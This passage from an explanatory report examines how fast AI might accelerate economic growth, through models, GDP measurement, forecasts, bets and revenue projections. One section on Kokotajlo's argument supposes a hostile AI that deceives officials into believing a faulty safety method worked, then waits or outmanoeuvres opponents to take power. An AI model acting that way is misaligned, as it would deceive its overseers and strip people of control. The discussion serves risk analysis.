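The feedback from research is also weak. Research receives a fixed share of output in any given year, so 32% more output funds 32% more research. With a return to research of 0.35, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the stock has risen by only 0.6% by 2030. New ideas do not make AI more capable, because users set AI's progress in advance. Korinek and colleagues therefore say their model cannot produce a singularity and probably understates how much AI speeds up innovation. Several reviewers made the same criticism.

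The table compares the four models. The figures for Davidson come from his guessed doubling times, treating growth as constant within each doubling.

| Model | Starting growth | Peak growth | Years between 5% and 30% | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 3% | 100% or more | about 6 to 8 | passes |
| GATE, headline range | 3% | 6% to 60% | under about 10, if growth reaches 30% | no one-year doubling |
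| Korinek and Suh | no single figure | no single figure | cannot be read | depends on how fast full automation comes |
| Anthropic, modest | 2%, US only | 2.4% by 2030 | does not reach 5% | cannot be settled |
| Anthropic, substantial | 2%, US only | 5.5% by 2030 | does not reach 30% | cannot be settled |
| Anthropic, extreme | 2%, US only | 16.6% by 2030 | does not reach 30% | cannot be settled |

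Korinek and Suh's scenarios include full automation within twenty years and within five years. If free machines took over the tasks evenly, the twenty-year scenario would pass easily and the five-year scenario only narrowly.

### What decides the shape of the path?

The spread of task difficulty has a large effect. Suppose again that machines are free and that each tenfold increase in computing power automates the same number of tasks. If q is 2^(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity between tasks, the path passes Christiano's test when full automation takes at least

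q² / (q − 1) years

This is because output doubles whenever the share of tasks left to people falls by a factor of q. The first one-year doubling can begin after another doubling is complete only if there were enough tasks at the start for both. The table converts this minimum time into a minimum spread of difficulty, which is the ratio of the computing power needed for the hardest tasks to that needed for the easiest.

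| Elasticity between tasks | Minimum time to automate everything | Minimum spread if computing power triples each year | Minimum spread if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.2 years | about 100-fold | about 17,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | about 200-fold | about 67,000-fold |
| 0.75 | 7.5 years | about 3,700-fold | about 30 million-fold |

A thousandfold spread would be enough to pass if computing power tripled each year and the elasticity was 0.5. With tenfold growth, AI would cross the same range in three years and the path would fail. So even if AI researchers knew exactly how hard each task was, they would still need to know how quickly computing power and algorithms would improve. (These limits ignore ordinary growth before automation begins, which would lower them slightly.)

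Within the range shown, a lower elasticity makes the test somewhat easier to pass. It holds output down while people still do many of the tasks, which delays the first one-year doubling and gives other doublings time to finish. So as long as automation is gradual, the bottlenecks that make economists doubt explosive growth also make abrupt explosive growth less likely.

Adoption delays can spread growth out or concentrate it in a jump. If AI becomes as capable as in Anthropic's extreme scenario but people use it for only a fifth of the work it can affect, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 5%, instead of the 14% it gives at 60% use. If use then rises to 60% over four years, productivity growth is a little over two percentage points higher in each of those years. If the same rise takes one year, growth is nearly ten points higher in that year. Anthropic's smooth adoption curves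 rule out such a jump, and Davidson's estimates do not include all the delays that could cause one.

The faster investment responds, the sooner growth can rise. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3% more capital when it becomes 1% more expensive to rent, which puts output in the extreme scenario 32% above the path without AI in 2030. The gap is 21% if investors supply only 1% more, and 43% if they supply as much as firms want at an unchanged price. The planner in GATE responds even before AI has proved useful, because the planner knows how much work AI will eventually do, so growth can reach an intermediate stage almost immediately with the default settings.

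Real investors have to guess how far automation will go. In GATE's optional version with uncertainty, the planner considers several possible futures that look identical at first. For example, AI might stop improving after automating 30% of tasks, stop at 60%, or go on to automate everything. If each is equally likely, the planner initially gives full automation a one-in-three chance. The probability rises to one half when AI passes 30%, and the planner becomes certain when it passes 60%. If the planner waited for this evidence, investment would be low during the early stages and could then rise quickly, so growth might skip a stage that a confident planner would have reached. But in GATE, full automation is always the true outcome. If AI could really stop at 60%, caution might be justified, and the one-year doubling might never come.

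At today's productivity, investment alone could not double output in a year. In Anthropic's model, the economy's capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so doubling it in a year would cost about 3.5 times that year's output, even without GATE's penalty for rapid expansion. For output to double within a year, AI would have to get far more out of existing buildings and machines, or new equipment would have to produce much more for its cost. Computers that replace expensive human labour could do this for office work. Whether new equipment could do the same in the rest of the economy depends on how productive robots and automated factories become, which none of these four models simulates in detail.

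## Would output statistics show the stages?

Growth models treat world output as a single known number, but statisticians have to combine lorries, haircuts and software into one figure that depends on the prices they use. If AI makes some things far cheaper than others, two reasonable methods can give different answers about whether output doubled in four years, in one year or not at all. Kokotajlo raises a different problem, that people could lose control of events before output accelerates on any measure.

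### How cheap goods lose their weight

Real output growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. If computing makes up 5% of spending, and people buy 40% more computing and 2% more of everything else, output grows by 3.9%.

Because of Baumol's effect, a good that becomes much cheaper often counts for less in this average. Suppose people spend half their money on AI services and half on care, and then AI services become cheaper while incomes and the price of care stay the same. The table shows how many times larger real output becomes.

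| Elasticity of substitution | AI services 10 times cheaper | AI services 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 |

If the elasticity is zero, a bundle that used to cost $1 costs $0.55 after the first tenfold fall in the price of AI services, and would still cost $0.50 if they were free. A further thousandfold fall therefore adds only 10% to output. If the elasticity is 1, AI services keep half of all spending, and every tenfold fall raises output by the same percentage.

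This matters because Christiano meant his test to show whether very powerful AI would arrive in a world that was already changing dramatically. A world where AI services were 10,000 times cheaper might be far stranger than one where they were 10 times cheaper, yet measured output could be almost the same.

### Whose prices?

Statisticians used to value every year's production at the prices of one fixed year. The blog post *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* shows how much the choice of year can matter. In its example, an economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, each worth $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to $0.10, and brass production rises to 15 units. Total output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

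The American economy has shown the same effect. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Growth is higher at the older prices because computers were so expensive then that those made in 1998 would have been worth far more.

To avoid this problem, the United States switched to a chained index in 1996, and most rich countries now use one. Statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, once at that year's prices and once at the previous year's, and take the geometric mean. They then multiply the yearly results together. In the apples-and-brass economy, the geometric mean of 3 and 1.36 is 2.02, so output about doubles.

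The choice of method can determine whether growth passes Christiano's test. Suppose an economy produces a constant $100 of ordinary goods each year, along with computing. The quantity of computing grows 2.5-fold a year for five years and then fourfold in the sixth. Its price falls at a constant rate throughout, from $10 a unit to $1 over the first five years.

| Year | Units of computing | Output at year 0 prices | Output at year 5 prices | Chained output (start = 100) |
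|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 105 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 113 | 101 | 106 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 132 | 103 | 116 |
| 3 | 8 | 180 | 108 | 132 |
| 4 | 20 | 300 | 120 | 160 |
| 5 | 50 | 600 | 150 | 208 |
| 6 | 200 | 2,100 | 300 | 386 |

At year 0 prices, output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5, after nearly tripling in the previous four years, so the path passes. At year 5 prices, the first one-year doubling comes a year later, after output has grown by only 48% in the previous four years, so the path fails. Chained output grows by 85% in the last year, just short of doubling. If computing quadruples again in the seventh year, chained output grows about 2.5-fold that year, after more than tripling in the previous four, so the chained path passes. The two fixed baskets give different results because computing grows faster over time. If it had grown by the same factor every year,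 changing the basket would have changed only the date of the doubling.

### When new goods slow growth

Chaining removes the arbitrary base year, but measured growth can still differ from what people would call progress. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the quantity of performances grows by 1% a year. People already have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although everyone has as much food as before and music too. If the quartets later disappeared, measured output would fall and end up lower than if nobody had invented them.

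AI could have this effect on a huge scale. In another of Trammell's examples, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Production of each good explodes in turn while total growth stays constant. He compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

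Trammell still considers explosive measured growth quite possible, since robots that build robots could multiply extremely fast. He gives about even odds that growth will peak at no more than ten times its present rate, or about 30% a year, which is too slow for output to double in one year. This is partly because something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, might hold output back. He also grants that GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world *feels* like it is changing, if people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. This is close to what Christiano wanted the test to capture.

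### Could the decisive events come first?

Kokotajlo's objection would hold even if statisticians measured output perfectly. He thinks the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they may require different capabilities and come after different delays.

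He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day could already be worth using to win a political struggle. A hostile AI might not need to seize power openly. If it could persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked, nobody would stop it, and it could wait. Governments might keep their best AI secret during a cold war, so that it never reached the market. AI propaganda might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do.

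Kokotajlo concludes that an earlier struggle over who would dominate the world was largely over before output showed anything unusual. Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850.

A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was fast by earlier standards. If it had held from 5000 BC to AD 1000, the population would have multiplied more than 4,000-fold, while common estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown as fast in some earlier centuries, so people at the time could have dismissed the change as noise. But he accepted that the industrial revolution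 supported his argument less than he had thought. Both agreed that the output of the leading countries would be a better early sign than world output.

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give warning, whether people take the danger seriously, whether there are many AI projects and different kinds of system, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. Two scenarios show how this could differ from Christiano's test:

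- Companies take years to adopt new AI. Its early uses are profitable and alarming, so everyone is on guard by the time a dangerous system appears. But the economic effects arrive together, and growth jumps from 3% to 300%. This is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fails the test.
- A government project suddenly builds human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is fast by Kokotajlo's definition but passes the test.

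According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Companies can develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so a system could affect the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. The scenarios show that the two definitions can disagree, but not how often they would. Kokotajlo expects them to agree more often than they would by chance.

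### What GDP counts late or not at all

When a family asks a free chatbot for help instead of paying a tutor, the tutoring drops out of GDP and nothing replaces it, even if the child learns just as much. Trammell describes GDP-B, a project meant to fill such gaps by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. But free services would have to be very valuable to hide an intermediate stage. For measured growth of 3% to conceal growth of 9%, the uncounted benefits would have to increase each year by about 6% of total output, or $1.6 trillion in the American economy of 2023.

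The time firms spend learning to use a new technology also distorts the statistics. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI, and output falls to 90. The following year, all 100 use the new methods and produce 120. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 33%. If statisticians counted the redesign as an investment worth 10 units, measured productivity would stay level and then rise by 20%.

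Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Many firms reorganising at the same time would hold down measured growth early on and exaggerate it later, which could make a gradual takeoff look abrupt. A commenter on Kokotajlo's argument pointed out that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly restructuring, and that such technologies can reduce output at first.

### What data centres add early

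Spending on data centres distorts the statistics in the other direction, because new buildings and equipment count towards GDP before the AI inside them produces anything. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) notes that AI already affects American GDP through this investment boom. Mugglehead, a business news site, reports an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025. It also reports the economist Jason Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in early 2025. Such percentages can be large simply because total growth is small.

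They also depend on how economists treat imports. If an American company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so American GDP does not change. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimate AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. This is an approximation, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Imports don't affect Christiano's test in the same way, because world output includes the chips wherever they are made.

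Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment was still booming later in the year, growing at an annual rate of 37.4% between July and September. A month later, the government revised its estimate of total growth to 4.3%, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new figures for software prices. Better price estimates therefore raised measured growth by a large part of a percentage point, though firms had not produced any more software.

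Computer prices can also rise unexpectedly. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter because demand for chips was so high. Some of the extra spending on equipment therefore paid for higher prices rather than more computing power.

Construction cannot make output statistics resemble an intermediate stage for long. Growth depends on the *increase* in spending, so if companies invest $700 billion in data centres both this year and next, that investment adds nothing to next year's growth. To lift world growth from 3% to 19% by itself, investment would have to rise each year by 16% of world output.

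### What is AI research worth?

Christiano concedes that takeoff could fairly easily be slow on some measures and fast on others. He thinks the result may depend mainly on the value given to AI research compared with other intellectual work.

Suppose the world economy produces 100, and companies spend 1 on AI research that will eventually bring benefits worth 100. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, so this research adds 1 to output. An accountant who could foresee the benefits might add nearly 100, and output would almost double years before the discoveries reached the rest of the economy. Christiano thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely on this second measure. But nobody could calculate that measure at the time, because they wouldn't yet know what the research would achieve.

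He also suggests valuing AI's work as if human intellectual work were equally valuable in every field. He calls this a fair reading of his original claim, though not the most charitable one. If AI did a lot of research before it did much other work, changing the value assigned to that research could change whether a path passes the test.

### Other things to measure

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) arranges public indicators of AI in the order they would normally change. AI first becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in and adopt it, and productivity rises across the economy only later. Measures of the earlier steps could give earlier warning than GDP, but each leaves out something important.

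| Measure | What it would reveal | When it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | What customers pay for AI | Early, once AI is useful enough to sell | Can fall while use rises; omits free and secret use |
| Share of tasks automated | How much work still needs people | Early, often before output rises much | Depends on how researchers divide and weight tasks |
| Energy use | The physical scale of the economy | Early for data centres, late for everything else | Better efficiency can hide growth |
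| Physical production | Whether machines are building more machines | Late, once robots and factories multiply | Omits software and most services |

Revenue depends on prices as well as use. In the apples-and-brass economy, brass production rises fivefold, but spending on brass falls from $3 to $1.50. If competition made AI cheaper just as quickly, AI revenue could fall while AI did far more work. Official data on AI sales are also poor. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, says American trade figures include foreign AI subscriptions in "computer services", along with work such as system design. In the second quarter of 2026, the whole category's exports were only about $22 billion at an annual rate. A commenter on Kokotajlo's argument suggested share prices as another early sign, since investors try to anticipate profits from AI. Kokotajlo thought the shares of AI companies would be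 a significantly better measure than world GDP, but not a great one.

The share of tasks automated is the measure closest to what drives growth in the bottleneck models, but data on AI use are a poor way to estimate it because they include tasks that people only partly hand over to AI.

Energy use is easier to compare over time, because a kilowatt-hour is the same in any year and needs no price. Trammell recommends it for measuring how quickly civilisation uses up the universe's resources. He would measure how well off people are by combining interest rates with how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

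Christiano's question could also be asked about energy use: would it double within four years before it first doubled within one? In Binder's model of sudden automation, it would. The energy question would still have an answer if machines killed everyone and kept building, but that answer would not show when people had lost control.

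## What do forecasters expect, and what do current figures show?

Most forecasters predict GDP, despite its faults, because they need a figure that somebody will publish. Metaculus users think a slow takeoff is somewhat more likely than a fast one. Most economists expect no takeoff in the next few decades, even if AI overtakes people at most kinds of work by 2030. So far, world growth fits the economists' view. But AI companies' revenue is growing so fast that a few more years at the same pace would prove the economists wrong.

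### The Metaculus questions

Three Metaculus questions bear directly on the subject. Two are the versions of Christiano's test described earlier. The third comes from WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, and asks only whether output will double within some four-year interval before 2050. In October 2025 the forecasts were:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
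|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | 57% | 222 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 61% | 45 |
| Any four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | 92 |

These numbers are inconsistent if they are all plain probabilities for the same period. Unless output has just fallen, a one-year doubling also doubles output over four years, so the 43% covers both slow and fast takeoffs, and the chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 can't be 57%. Users were probably assuming that output would take off at some point and judging only whether the takeoff would be slow or fast. In that case, the forecasts imply about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050, in which a four-year doubling comes first, and about an 18% chance of a fast one.

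The 61% forecast is oddly low, since almost any takeoff would count as a yes if the two doublings may overlap. Either users read the question more strictly than its title requires, or they allowed for the possibility that no takeoff happens.

Metaculus rewards accurate forecasts with points, but users have little incentive to forecast accurately on these questions. The questions close around the start of 2030 and resolve around 2050, so a user who improves a forecast today will wait more than twenty years for the points. Nobody will collect any points if AI kills everyone, which can also bias the forecasts. Suppose a user gives 40% to a slow takeoff, 20% to a fast one that people survive and 40% to a fast one that kills everyone. The user's honest forecast for a slow takeoff is 40%. But only the first two outcomes can affect the user's score, and a slow takeoff has two-thirds of their combined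 probability, so a forecast of 67% has the highest expected score.

Few people seem to be updating their forecasts, either. The four-before-one forecast was 57% in April 2025, with 221 forecasters, and still 57% six months later, with 222. Between September and October 2025, the predicted date of transformative AI on a related question moved from December 2040 to May 2042, while the number of forecasters rose from 162 to 163.

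### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups about the future of the American economy. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* lists 69 economists, 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

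Everyone forecast growth for 2030 and 2050, allowing for all the uncertainties. They also read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030, gave each a probability and forecast growth again on the assumption that it came true:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
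- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions don't specify how widely firms use that ability.

The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. That includes the employees of AI companies, though those 27 people may not represent their industry. Government agencies and private firms typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

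In the rapid scenario, the experts' median growth forecast rises only to about 4%, and the economists' to 3.5%. At 4%, output doubles in about 18 years. Doubling in eight years would require more than twice that growth rate. According to Klement on Investing, only the AI industry group expected more than 4%. The experts did expect large effects on work. They forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs.

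The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and the moderate and rapid scenarios 61% together. These probabilities may be too high because the survey had no scenario for less progress than the slow one describes. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticises a similar question in another of the institute's surveys for offering only three scenarios.

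Median forecasts also don't reflect small chances of very high growth. An economist who gives a 10% chance to growth of 30% and a 90% chance to growth of 2.5% has a median forecast of 2.5% but an average of more than 5%. Karger and colleagues found that the range of plausible outcomes widened considerably in the rapid scenario.

In a more recent survey by the institute, about 80% of each group expected little visible change in the world between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The question did not mention GDP. In a separate analysis, the institute attributed modest growth forecasts to uneven adoption, limited supplies of energy and chips, and the precedent of electrification and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

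### Why are some predictions so much higher?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. They come from banks such as Goldman Sachs, international organisations such as the OECD, academics and Epoch AI. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, for example, assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive. Since cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, overall productivity would rise by 18% over ten years, or about 1.8 percentage points a year. They added one point a year for faster innovation, for a total of about 2.8 points a year.

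| Estimate | Effect on yearly growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| OECD, 2024 | +0.25 to 0.6 points | AI saves 30% of costs on the tasks it helps with |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | Firms adopt AI widely, but robots play no part |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | +2.8 points | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive and innovation speeds up |
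| Korinek and Suh | growth reaches 18% | Automation is complete within twenty years |
| GATE | growth reaches 30% | AI can eventually do every task |

The last two rows give model results that assume AI can do everything, and the modellers may not expect those results to happen. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally predict that American growth would average 30% over the next ten years.

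Some well-known claims from AI companies are also milder than they sound. EconoTimes reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. American GDP is about $31.5 trillion now, so it would have to grow by 8.7% a year for four years. If Clark's figure includes inflation, real growth would be a little over 6%. Neither rate would double output in eight years.

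AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap between forecasts to three disagreements: whether AI can learn tasks with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person; whether regulation, liability and habit will keep firms from using it; and whether it can automate innovation. As of May 2026, the evidence supported the sceptics' view. Wages in jobs that AI does well had not fallen relative to other wages in the way rapid automation would suggest, and patents per researcher had not begun to rise.

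The survey by Karger and colleagues helps separate these explanations. In its rapid scenario, AI can do most difficult tasks and much research work, yet economists forecast growth of only 3.5%. So most of them must expect slow adoption or some other obstacle to limit how much even very capable AI raises growth.

The delay would have to be very long if AI were also cheap. With free machines and an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks eventually quadruples output. Adoption would have to take more than ninety years for that gain to add only 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. But the rapid scenario only requires AI to match the cost of people, and a firm gains nothing from replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same. Some economists may have imagined capable AI that stays expensive.

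Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement over long-run outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that the main disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. Two economists who disagree only about the speed of progress might both expect growth of 2% without rapid progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their average forecasts would be 2.2% and 2.6%. Two who disagree only about the economic effects might both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 10%. Their averages would be 2.2% and 3.6%.

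People's views of AI may not be consistent with their views of growth. Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* describes a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The researchers put the median answers into Anthropic's economic model, and the results were close to the model's "substantial" scenario, in which growth reaches about 5.5% by 2030. That is more than twice the 2.5% that the public gave when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly.

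### A bet at four to one

In August 2026, Benjamin Moll, a sceptic of double-digit growth, and several others bet money on whether such growth will occur. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if real American GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak, in any quarter up to the end of 2033.

| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
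|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

Measuring from the previous peak rules out recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 in a year, it would have grown by more than 15% but would be only 4% above its peak. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The bettors also adjust the stakes for inflation.

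The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll. By November, the bet seems to have grown, with the odds still at four to one. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, and adds the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to the side betting on fast growth and Robin Hanson to the other.

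Odds of four to one imply a 20% chance of fast growth, but the bettors on the fast side probably think the chance is much higher. Explosive growth would make most of them richer, so they would value the winnings less. If a dollar were worth only half as much to Albanie in a boom, he would expect to gain from the bet only if he thought the chance was at least one in three. If the same were true for Ho, he could think the chance was as high as one in three and still accept. The fast side also can't collect if the boom ends in catastrophe.

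The bet does not distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. Its threshold is growth of 15% a year, which doubles output in five years. An economy that had just reached an intermediate stage would settle the bet, as would one that had skipped every stage. Even the fastest growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which Qazinform gives as 15.4% in the year to 2030, is only slightly above the threshold.

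In an older bet, Matthew Barnett, whose definitions of takeoff appeared earlier, bet the sceptic Ted Sanders that the world's real output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in some year before 2043. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduces the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It. A 30% rise in the world's energy consumption would also count, so Barnett could win even if GDP left out much of the expansion.

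### Growth and adoption today

World growth shows no sign of a takeoff. The IMF forecasts 3.1% for 2026, and Oxford Economics' *World Economic Prospect* forecast 2.7%, after three years of growth between 2.7% and 3%. Much of the gap is probably because the IMF values output at purchasing power parity, which gives more weight to poorer countries, where growth is faster.

American growth is higher, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but much of it comes from building data centres. EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the four quarters to September. It also quotes the economist Gad Levanon, who forecasts that, without a recession, growth will average 3% to 4% a year through 2031, still well below the rate that would double output in eight years.

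The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. In May, AI Frontiers had put the share below 10% in most sectors, so either a few sectors use far more AI than the rest or the survey questions differed. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) describes a survey of chief economists in which 97% expected adoption to increase over the next twelve months and 69% expected meaningful productivity gains.

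At the recent pace of six percentage points a year, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms from earlier technologies tended to begin once about half of businesses had adopted them. But adoption surveys count a firm that uses AI to write adverts the same as one that has automated its accounts, so they could miss a rapid rise in the amount of work AI does.

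### Projecting AI revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts OpenAI's growth in 2025 at 200% to 300% and Anthropic's at around 800%. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Three more quarters at that rate would have brought it to $800 billion a year, which implies that it started 2026 at about $10 billion. Companies with several billion dollars in annual revenue have almost never grown by more than 100% a year.

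OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. In September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue rose about 4.5-fold in nine months or less, from around $30 billion to $135 billion. The later total is about 0.11% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

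The next table projects this share forward, holding the rest of world output constant.

| Autumn of | Revenue doubles each year | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 2028 | 0.45% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 2030 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29% |
| 2031 | 3.6% | 27% | 115% |
| 2032 | 7.2% | 82% | 461% |

If revenue were a good measure of AI output and added to the rest of the economy, annual tripling of AI revenue would raise world growth by about 0.2, 0.7 and 2 percentage points respectively over the next three years. The first year in which world output doubled would begin around the end of 2032, close to the line between a slow and a fast takeoff. If AI revenue quadrupled each year, that year would begin in early 2031, and growth would skip the four-year stage. If AI revenue only doubled each year, world output would never double within a year. Anyone who expects world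 growth of about 2.5% in 2030 must therefore think that AI revenue will soon grow much more slowly than it has, or that AI output will mostly replace other output.

AI may replace existing work rather than add to it. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and cuts $1 million from wages while doing the same work, AI revenue rises but total output does not, unless the people who lost their jobs produce something else. Revenue also includes money that AI companies pay to chip makers and power stations, and adding up companies' revenue can count the same dollar twice when one company resells another's model. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it overstates what a growing company earned over the past year.

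Revenue can also understate AI output, because a company that uses its own models for research reports no sale. The reported totals for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out Google and every other developer. If these errors stayed the same size, they would not change the projection much, since doubling the starting share brings the dates forward by only about six months to a year. A change in the growth rate matters far more, and revenue growth that comes from customers switching to AI from other suppliers will slow once most of them have switched.

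### What long-term interest rates imply

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die before then have no reason to save for that time. If investors thought either outcome likely, they would demand higher interest on loans lasting decades. Long-term interest rates should therefore rise before explosive growth begins, whether AI turns out well or badly.

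In a simple version of the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + growth of income per person

If people discount the future by 1% a year and incomes grow by 1.5% a year, the real interest rate is 2.5%, about the yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds in 2025. If incomes grew by 15% a year, the rate would be 16%.

It might seem to follow that investors see almost no chance of explosive growth. But the price of a bond is an average over possible futures, and the bond keeps its full value in those where growth stays normal. Suppose growth might jump to 15% after ten years and stay there for the next twenty. The thirty-year rate depends on how likely investors think this is:

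| Chance of explosive growth | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 11.5% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to the bond's yield. Even growth far faster than 15% could add hardly any more, because the bond can at worst become worthless, and the chance of that is still only 20%. Ordinary changes in monetary policy and government borrowing move long-term rates by more than this. A yield near 2.5% is therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but we can't tell from it whether they put the chance at zero or at the 20% in Moll's bet.

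Interest rates would respond even less if savers expected the owners of AI companies to receive most of the gains. Workers who feared losing their wages to AI would want to save more, which would push rates down and counter the upward pressure from people who borrowed more because they expected to be richer.

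## How does the shape of acceleration affect when policy must act?

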